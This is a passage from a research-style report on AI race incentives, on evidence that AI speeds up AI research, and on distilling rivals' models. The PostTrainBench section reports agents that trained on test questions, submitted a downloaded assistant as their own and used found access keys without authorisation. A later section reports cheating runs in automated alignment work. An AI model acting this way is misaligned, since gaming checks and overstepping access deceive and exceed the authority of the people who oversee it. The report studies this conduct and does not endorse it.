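Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal. A developer that delays publishing keeps a head start until it publishes. Developers can also do private research outside the shared frontier. Finally, findings reach foreign rivals, which his model leaves out.

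Even a short delay before findings reach rivals can restore the full incentive to race. If every finding reached rivals after exactly three months, a case Gan does not work out, a developer could never get more than three months ahead, so its chance of winning the prize could not rise above about 39%. But when the developers are level, the first month of head start would be worth as much as it is without diffusion, because nothing would have leaked yet, so they would still race as fast as they do without diffusion.

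Renting out an AI is much closer to this delayed diffusion than to full publication. Customers get the model's output but not the methods used to build it, and they get access only after the seller has had time to use the model internally. They also keep their own findings private. Such sales can bring more developers close to the frontier while leaving each with a reason to be first.

### When two firms hold back

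In the undercutting game, the leader has no safety at all when its lead is zero. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion by letting two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. Each firm advances at a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed g that neither firm can influence. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

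The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as unattractive as it actually is. There are two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), racing is stable and the firms cannot keep pace with safety permanently.
- Between that value and (1 − g) × α, both racing and restraint are stable.
- Above (1 − g) × α, restraint is stable but unconditional racing is not.

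In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advanced at 0.9 of the maximum speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety progress therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, as does greater danger.

Between the cutoffs, a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader with a small advantage and an effective hazard of 0.9. If the rival will race whatever happens, the leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its current profit by racing and 0.3396 by slowing to the pace of safety until the rival catches up. It therefore races, for a gain of about 1.5%. If the leader expects the rival to slow down after catching up, it lets the rival catch up, and both then advance at the pace of safety.

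A firm can therefore lose its whole lead and remain careful, as long as it and its rival each expect the other to hold back. This weakens the second link considerably, unless the leader is already well above the safety threshold. In that case, it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing.

Restraint also requires each firm to notice when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm that secretly races can use this lag to build a lead before its rival responds. Whatever the length of the lag, restraint fails below the lower cutoff and holds above the upper one.

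If the hazard is between the cutoffs and always stays below the upper one, restraint holds only up to a maximum lag. With the same profit figures, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, their formula gives a maximum lag of 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9 and 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. The units don't correspond to calendar time, but the maximum lag is about seven times as long at the higher hazard.

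If a leader protects its lead by keeping its best model internal, followers cannot use the model, but they also cannot see how far the leader has got, which makes them less likely to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could reveal internal progress without a release. But in their model, firms choose only their speed, and safety improves at the same rate whatever they spend.

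### Whether customers or research pay for safety

A developer that wants to use more compute for safety must take it from customers or from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares these options for a single developer under a regulator. The developer starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. Moving compute from customers to safety reduces their service but doesn't delay any new capability. If the compute comes from capability research instead, progress slows, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes customers wait longer for better models.

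In Gan's main comparison, moving a unit of compute to safety cuts 25% more hazard if the unit comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. Which source is better depends on how much compute customers can use after the takeoff ends, when capability research no longer needs its chips. If customers can use all of those chips, their share of compute rises from 45% to 95%. Taking compute from research delays that increase, which makes the loss per unit about 68% larger than if the compute came from customers, so it is better to take it from customers. If their share stays at 45%, it is better to take it from research. The two sources are equally good if the share is 63.5%.

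A developer in a race can spend more on safety without giving up any of its technical lead if it takes the compute from customer services. In Gan's model, customers are allowed to lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff. Spending the freed compute on safety early reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, which is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule he tested that also cuts capability research. A leader with a close rival could therefore put much more compute into safety without slowing down.

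Customers can leave, which weakens this argument. The model has no prices and no competitor for dissatisfied customers to switch to, so it leaves out the revenue the developer would lose and the chips that revenue would have bought. A developer that sells to its rivals might limit their access before other customers' access, but Gan does not distinguish between customers.

He represents the rival only by a deadline. No capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because the rival would need about a year to catch up. At the main service budget, none of the rules he reports for these two cases delays a capability by more than 5.5 months. The rival's catch-up time could therefore halve without changing how much the developer should spend on safety. In his catch-up equation, rented AI would have to speed up the rival's own research about fourfold to halve that time.

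According to figures Gan cites, safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026, and one frontier developer's accounts for that year show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If most of that went to capability research, the case for taking compute for safety from research is stronger than in his main scenario, because a small cut in a large research share causes little delay.

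### A race between volunteers

All these models assume that developers calculate their best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and based their main analysis on 338. Each participant played a company competing with one other participant's company.

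In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of the experiment's currency, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end received 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied received 50 each.

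Players who chose Unsafe also risked losing all their earnings from the game, but only if they won or tied. The risk was at its maximum for a player who had chosen Unsafe in every round, and half that for a player who had done so in half the rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups.

The table shows players' expected earnings under these rules if they make the same choice in every round of a nine-round game, the average length.

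| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher risks, a player does best by making the same choice, Safe or Unsafe, that they expect from their opponent. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, the best choice also depends on what the rival is likely to do.

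The results supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe in 56% of decisions after the first round at both 60% and 90% risk. The standardised difference between the groups (Cohen's d) was −0.03, practically zero. A separate test of participants' willingness to gamble did not predict their choices either. In the 10% risk group, which the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The standardised differences between that group and the other two were fairly small, at 0.34 and 0.32.

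The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis. In the most complete regression, each additional step ahead of the opponent reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% when both players had just chosen Safe (p = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first choice, the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.113). But players who had just chosen Unsafe were estimated to be more likely to choose it again the further ahead they were. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that falling behind makes people less careful.

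The evidence for imitation is stronger. In the same regression, when a player had just chosen Safe and the gap between the players was average, an opponent's Unsafe choice raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round by about 83%. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). If companies behave similarly, a leader may respond more to how careful its rivals are than to how close they are.

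Companies differ from these volunteers in ways that could make them more or less likely to choose the unsafe option. They have staff who object, customers who can leave and regulators who can intervene, but they also have investors and billions of dollars at stake. The volunteers could earn a bonus of at most £5 for about 20 minutes' work, and their risky choices endangered only their own earnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. They all faced the same competitive pressure, so the experiment cannot show how they would have behaved with less of it. It shows that people who are not especially fond of risk will often choose the unsafe option when it is faster. This makes the models' assumption about incentives more plausible, but it does not measure how strongly a company would respond.

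## Tests and company figures on AI doing AI research and coding

How much a follower gains from renting an AI depends on how much the AI speeds up research. The speedup used in models of catching up is an assumption, and nobody has measured it at a developer that is trying to overtake another. The closest evidence comes from tests on smaller jobs, such as fixing existing software or training a small model, and from figures that leading developers publish about their own work.

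### Trials with programmers

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run two randomised trials with experienced open-source developers. In the first, in early 2025, 16 developers listed tasks from projects they already worked on, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is little evidence about today's tools, but such a large error is a good reason to doubt people's later estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

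METR's second trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers needed 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gains were larger, because more developers now refuse to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. It considers the new data very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up.

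Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's own estimates. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, 71 of them researchers, about their work in early 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly improve the next model.

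Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could look up the public output of two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating.

### Training a small model with an agent

A follower with its own chips could rent an AI agent and leave it to train a model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a small scale. An agent is given a base model, which has only learned to continue text. It has to improve the model's score on one test through post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant. The agent gets ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and access to the internet, but no starter code or training data. The benchmark uses four open base models with about 1.7 to 4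 billion parameters, and seven tests that cover mathematics, science, programming, tool use, creative writing and medical advice. An agent may not train on the test questions or hand in a different model. If an AI judge detects cheating, the run gets the base model's score.

In the original results, from March 2026, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.6. The models it trained scored 23.2% on average, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the official assistants that developers had made from the same models. The untrained models reached 18.1% when Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, so much of the agents' improvement may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format.

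Agents did better on some narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, which means requesting an outside tool with exactly the right inputs. Google's official assistant scored 67%, but Google had trained it for many tasks, while the agent could sacrifice other abilities to score well on this one test.

*TrainExplorer* (2026) has newer scores, from November, for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. The last column, calculated from those scores, shows what share of the gap in scores between the untrained model and the official assistant each agent closed.

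| Who did the post-training | Average score | Function calling | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 4.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 30.3 | 0 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 47 | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5 | 93.5 | 79% |
| The official team | 44.8 | 84 | 100% |

In March, Opus 4.6 had covered 36% of the distance, though that figure averages all four base models and so isn't strictly comparable.

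Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, did almost as well as Opus 4.8 at post-training small models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 6.2 points higher than Kimi K3, but function calling alone adds seven points to GPT-5.6 Sol's weighted average and nothing to Kimi K3's. On the other six tests together, Kimi K3 was slightly ahead. Function-calling scores also vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 51 points for one OpenAI agent in the March results. A follower that wanted such an agent would therefore gain little, and perhaps nothing, by renting a leader's model instead of using an open one. As recently as March, the best open-weight agent, GLM 5, scored 13.9%, far behind Opus 4.6.

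The software around a model also affects the result. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own coding tool and 7.7% in an open-source alternative. Kimi K3 reached its score in Anthropic's tool, Claude Code, so a follower may benefit from a leader's software even when it uses a different model. Followers can also build such software themselves. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that have raised PostTrainBench scores by organising the agent's search for data or its sequence of experiments. The paper itself provides practice tasks for training a model to be better at post-training. A developer that successfully trained its own model this way would have less need to rent a leader's.

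A full set of 28 runs with Opus 4.6 cost $600–750 for the agent and up to about $840 for the chips, or less than $60 for each trained model. But official post-training takes thousands of chip-hours instead of ten, and the benchmark leaves out training the base model, an earlier and far more expensive stage. Somebody also has to check the agents' work, because some trained on the test questions and some downloaded a finished assistant and submitted it as their own. Others found access keys for paid AI services and used them without authorisation to generate training data.

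### Research questions without a score

An agent on PostTrainBench can always check whether its last change raised the score, but researchers often have no such measure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The agents could not look up the answers, and the researchers who had spent months on each question could judge the agents' work.

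Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for chips, and full use of the internet. The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed directions close to those the original authors had taken. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. The authors gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

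Neither agent spent even half of its budget for the model, so more money would not have saved these papers. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and did not change course afterward. As instructed, they asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and the reviews raised many of the objections the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tool, nearly all of these failures recurred.

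Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The ratings were so low that these biases probably didn't decide the outcome. Kirgis and colleagues have released most of the material so that others can judge it, and they plan to repeat the exercise with newer models.

Agents do far better when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test in which Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They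 recovered 97% of the difference between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, for about $18,000. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Anthropic also has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. It deliberately selected 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unproductive path, and had various models propose what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's proposal above the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because the test covers only moments when the researchers chose badly, it cannot show that Claude's judgement is better than theirs in general.

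This difference between fixed and open goals probably favours followers, who often know that a result is possible and can measure how close they have come, while a leader has to decide what to try next without knowing whether it will work. Reproducing published research is the clearest case. Anthropic reports that success on CORE-Bench, in which a model reruns a paper's code with its data, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. But leading developers rarely publish the code and data behind their best models, so a follower would have to reconstruct much more than CORE-Bench requires.

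### The same labour on safety

A leading developer can use AI researchers to work on safety as well as to move faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults of AI models, including deception, flattery, invented facts and obedience to disguised harmful requests. Five copies worked on each fault in parallel. Each copy read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and saw its scores on three to five tests of the fault. The copy then tried again, and could keep going for up to 48 hours.

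Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each test, then took the geometric mean across tests. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests but none of it on a third would score zero, so the agents had to find methods that improved every test. The agents could not copy a stronger model's behaviour, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general ability. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on another test the agents never saw. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger.

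For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years of experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, and the AI took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Five copies at about $4 an hour each would cost around $130 for that time, plus the cost of the chips. The human researchers received $150 an hour.

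Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison is unfair to the humans. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so included some luck. Chen and colleagues take the comparison as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the tests and refining the methods that the AI finds.

They also used Claude Sonnet 5 to post-train an early version of Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, it scored close to the released model on the same ten faults. If that held more widely, a leader under pressure could make its models considerably safer without much delay, but only by fixing faults that can already be measured. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much of alignment research is hard to supervise, and that automating it could produce a convincing case for a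 model's safety with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Chen and colleagues chose measurable faults partly for this reason, but still had to exclude 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating.

Cheap AI labour could therefore shift safety work towards tasks that have benchmarks. A developer short of time might finish the measurable part quickly and neglect the rest. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, argues that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because its results are harder to measure. It recommends that developers track how much AI helps their safety teams compared with other teams, since there is very little data on this.

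According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, safety took about 12% of the computing power for research done by AI at Anthropic in one week of July 2026, compared with 6% for all its AI research. Anthropic apparently devotes a larger share of its AI labour than of its other research resources to safety, though a single week is too little to establish a pattern. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Anthropic classed work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally, so the true safety shares may be higher.

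### More code than progress

When AI speeds up coding in an ordinary workplace, human review can fail to keep up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company under a "2x mandate" as AI came to write about 90% of its pull requests, the proposed changes that programmers submit for approval. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. After the mandate, changes written by AI took 22% longer from start to finish than other changes, after the researchers adjusted for size, author and month.

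A company that triples its number of pull requests may not achieve three times as much, because programmers may be splitting the same work into more pieces or writing code of little use. This matters even more for a follower than for an ordinary software company, because the follower wants a better model. Unless it also gets more chips for experiments and more people who can judge the results, most of the extra code will wait in a queue or add little. The follower can shorten the queue by letting AI review the code, as this company did, but it then risks missing errors that would ruin a large training run.

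Public AI research is less automated than this company's. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the period it covers, 17% of pull requests had traceable signs of AI writing. This is a lower limit, because much AI use leaves no trace. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such signs, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with them. That difference disappears if each contributor counts equally, so a small number of very active people may account for it.

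Epoch AI looked for the same effect at OpenAI, using the public code of its programming tool, Codex. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged change without AI. By their estimates, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing fraction of days. This is good evidence that some engineers now produce much more code than an unaided person could, but weaker evidence of time saved, since an engineer without AI would have skipped some of that work.

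### Figures from the developers

Anthropic has published more about AI in its own research than other developers have, and its figures measure quite different things.

| Figure | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | May 2026 | Share of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote |
| 8 times | Second quarter of 2026 | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
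| 4 times | March 2026 | Median estimate by 130 research staff of their output with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI |
| 26% | August 2026 | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" |
| Less than 2 times | April and August 2026 | Overall pace of Anthropic's AI research, compared with no AI |

The first figure was in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. It measures who wrote the code, so it could reach 100% without any gain in speed. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the measure counts lines regardless of quality. Anthropic also expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below the fourfold gain its staff reported.

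The 26% comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Anthropic rated its work from internal records such as Slack messages. The share at AL4 was below 1% in February 2026. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached AL3 or AL4, and none had reached AL5.

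A task counts towards this index whether it takes an hour or a month off the schedule. If Claude leads a quarter of the work and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project can go at most about a third faster, even if Claude's quarter takes no time. The index therefore shows who does the work but not how much faster the research goes.

OpenAI made a similar claim in July 2026, when it advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, doesn't mention this.

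### From eight times the code to less than twice the speed

The largest figure in the table and the smallest can both be right. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR who gives this as his own opinion, works out what eight times the code would mean for a researcher's total output. His simplest model is

U = M^β

Here M is the factor by which code output increases, β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and U is the factor by which their total output increases if AI helps with nothing else. Kwa sets β at one half, so U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. When he varies how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, U mostly stays between 2.75 and 3.1. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, U falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

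Even this could be too high. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. Dividing Anthropic's figure by 1.8 would leave 4.4 times the code and roughly 1.8 to 2.1 times the total output. Researchers may also write code that hardly matters, or spend longer on coding because it has become more fun. AI help with reading, planning or analysis would raise the figure. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

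The pace of research depends on chips as well as researchers' output, so Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same compute, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive would speed up research as a whole by a factor of about 1.66. That is consistent with the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic put the effect "well short of" a sustained doubling of its pace. In August, Anthropic still did not believe its research was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Amodei's February estimate of 15 to 20% was much lower than Kwa's, but it came before most of the increase in code.

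If a follower got the same benefit, its catch-up time in Gan's equation would fall from about 12 months to a little under ten. This assumes the follower would otherwise use no AI, which is unrealistic when open-weight models are available. If the follower's own AI already doubled its researchers' output and the rented one raised it to 2.5 times, its research would go about 13% faster and it would catch up less than three weeks sooner. Both results depend on Greenblatt's rule and on figures that nobody outside Anthropic can check.

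Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures that would help to narrow this down, and they recommend using several together because each misses something. Experiments can compare people, AI and mixed teams on identical tasks, but the tasks lack the vague aims and long schedules of real research. Surveys are cheap and can cover every kind of work, but they rely on people's impressions. Records of how researchers spend their time, or of how often AI-written work has defects, come from real projects but take more effort to collect and may intrude on privacy. A company's spending on chips as a share of its research budget is easy to calculate and might reveal automation, but that share would also rise if the company decided to train larger models.

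Companies also tend to publish strong results and can omit weak ones. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to what its employees have. The evaluators could at least check how Anthropic arrives at its numbers.

### Which followers gain, and how late

No study compares what strong and weak AI developers gain from the same model. In METR's survey, people reported larger gains if they used AI more, had more experience with it, or worked at start-ups. This could mean that a follower needs time to learn to use a rented AI well, or that people who find AI helpful use it more.

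Other evidence suggests that skill matters less when the goal is clear. Chen and colleagues started 30 of their AI runs from a human researcher's idea and let the AI choose its own direction in 30 others. Starting from the researcher's idea did not improve the results. On a problem with good tests, a follower without experts might therefore get about as much from the AI as one that employs them. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had no good tests to rely on, and they failed at the decisions that an experienced researcher would make. A follower with a few good research leaders and too few engineers would probably gain the most, because the AI could do the engineering while its own staff made those decisions.

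Developers seldom say when their staff began using a model, so it is hard to tell how long they had it before outsiders could rent it. Anthropic's charts mark internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its release, but without dates. Its staff were already estimating the model's effect on their work in March 2026, and the system card appeared in April. Kwa also links the model to the first quarter of 2026, when code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level to 5.8 times. If he is right, Anthropic used Mythos Preview for a substantial part of that quarter, and its head start on outsiders was probably between one and three months. During those months a follower could rent only the previous model, and Anthropic's engineers had produced less than half as much code with that model.

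## Using a rival's model to label data and train a new one

A follower can use a rented AI to train its own model, and it keeps what that model learns even if it loses access to the AI. It can train the model to imitate the AI's answers, or have the AI grade other answers or write practice tasks.

### Imitating the answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one accordingly. To distil a stronger model (the teacher) into its own (the student), a follower takes these steps:

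1. It collects prompts that cover the ability it wants, such as repairing faulty code.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers, for instance by running the code.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning.

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the method its name in 2015, but their student learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as its final choices. With access to those probabilities, training minimises this quantity:

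loss = −Σₜ Σᵥ p(v) × log q(v)

Without them, the student has only the teacher's text, and training minimises a simpler one:

loss = −Σₜ log q(yₜ)

Here t indexes the positions in the answer and v indexes the tokens in the vocabulary. The teacher's probability for a token, given the prompt and the text so far, is p, and the student's is q. yₜ is the token the teacher wrote at position t.

Suppose the teacher gives "rises" a 70% probability of being the next word, "grows" 20% and "falls" 10%. With the first formula, the student learns from all three probabilities at once. With the second, it learns from a single sampled word, and would need ten samples on average to see "falls" once. Over many samples the two losses average out to the same value, so a follower without the probabilities can partly make up for their absence by buying more answers.

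Customers of the leading closed models have to use the second formula because the first requires the model's probabilities. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that developers don't give customers access to these. Anyone can compute them for an open-weight model.

Leading developers also tend to hide the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) that answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. A rival that gets only the answer has to guess how the model reached it.

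### Grading answers

Developers now get much of a model's performance from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes its successful attempts more likely. In a simple version, the student writes several answers to one task, each answer i receives a reward rᵢ, and training minimises

loss = −Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) × log q(yᵢ)

where r̄ is the average reward for that task and q(yᵢ) is the probability that the student gives to its own answer yᵢ. Answers that score above average become more likely and the others less likely.

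The rented model can supply the rewards by grading the student's answers. The follower gives it a task, an answer and a rubric, such as two points for finding the fault and one for explaining it, and gets back a score. If the student writes 16 answers to each of 100,000 tasks, the follower needs 1.6 million scores.

A cheaper way is to have the rented model pick the better of two answers a limited number of times, and then to train a separate reward model on its choices:

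loss = −log σ(s(better) − s(worse))

The reward model gives each answer a score s, and the function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Once the reward model is trained, the follower can run it on its own chips to grade any number of answers.

A student model trained on the teacher's grades can learn to give better answers than the teacher's own, because recognising a good answer can be easier than writing one. But it can also learn to exploit the teacher's grading mistakes, for instance by writing long, confident answers if the teacher overrates them.

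### Writing tasks

The rented model can also write the tasks, each with an automatic check such as a set of software tests. The follower then drops tasks that the student always or never solves. Every answer to such a task earns the same reward, so rᵢ − r̄ is zero and the student learns nothing from it. Lambert says getting the prompts is now often the hardest part of building a training set, especially prompts with a carefully designed environment for reinforcement learning.

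Good tasks stay useful longer than good answers because the follower can reuse them to train its next model. And since the check supplies the reward, the student may find solutions that the task's author could not. But the student has to make all the attempts itself. Lambert points out that generating these attempts takes most of the compute used in reinforcement learning, and that another model's text cannot replace them. A rival's model therefore saves a follower short of chips the least compute in reinforcement learning, the part of training that has grown most.

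The same problem affects on-policy distillation, a newer method in which the student writes an answer and the teacher's probabilities are used to score each token. Developers of closed models keep these probabilities private, so a follower normally has to use its own models or open ones as teachers.

### What AI labelling replaces, and what it costs

Before AI labelling, developers paid people to write sample answers, rank pairs of answers and mark errors. In an early study, *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human rankings with an AI's. They trained one summarising model on human preferences and another on the AI's. Human judges preferred the AI-trained model to the starting model almost as often as they preferred the human-trained one, 71% of the time against 73%.

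The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, gives examples of this practice. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models. Chinese companies still employed specialists to prepare the material. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

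Using a rival's model to label data can be cheap. The largest campaign that Anthropic reported in February 2026, by the Chinese developer MiniMax, involved more than 13 million exchanges, each a prompt and a reply. If the average exchange had 2,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $15, MiniMax would have paid $390,000 for 26 billion tokens, or three cents an exchange.

Lee and colleagues estimate that it costs $0.67 to have a person compare two summaries. Thirteen million such judgments would cost about $8.7 million, 22 times the AI's $390,000. The programming tasks that MiniMax wanted take far more skill, so human answers would cost even more. METR paid experienced developers $50 an hour in its second trial. At that rate, 13 million answers would cost $325 million if each took half an hour to write.

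In practice, a follower would pay people for a much smaller, carefully chosen set of examples rather than spend $325 million, so the real saving is smaller than these figures suggest. Using the AI could also cost more. If each exchange took 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Lambert supposes, the bill would rise to between $2 million and $4.9 million at the same price per token. That is still tiny next to the $100 billion that Amodei thinks a new entrant would need.

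### How much a student gains

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model compares imitation with independent learning. DeepSeek trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked answers to reasoning problems, and another copy with reinforcement learning alone. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
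|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student trained on R1's answers | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Same model, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

A student model trained to imitate the teacher scored 7 to 26 points higher than one that learned independently, but 7 to 9 points lower than the much larger teacher. DeepSeek concluded that surpassing the teacher might still require a stronger base model and more reinforcement learning. The student had favourable conditions, since DeepSeek owned the teacher and could use its full reasoning.

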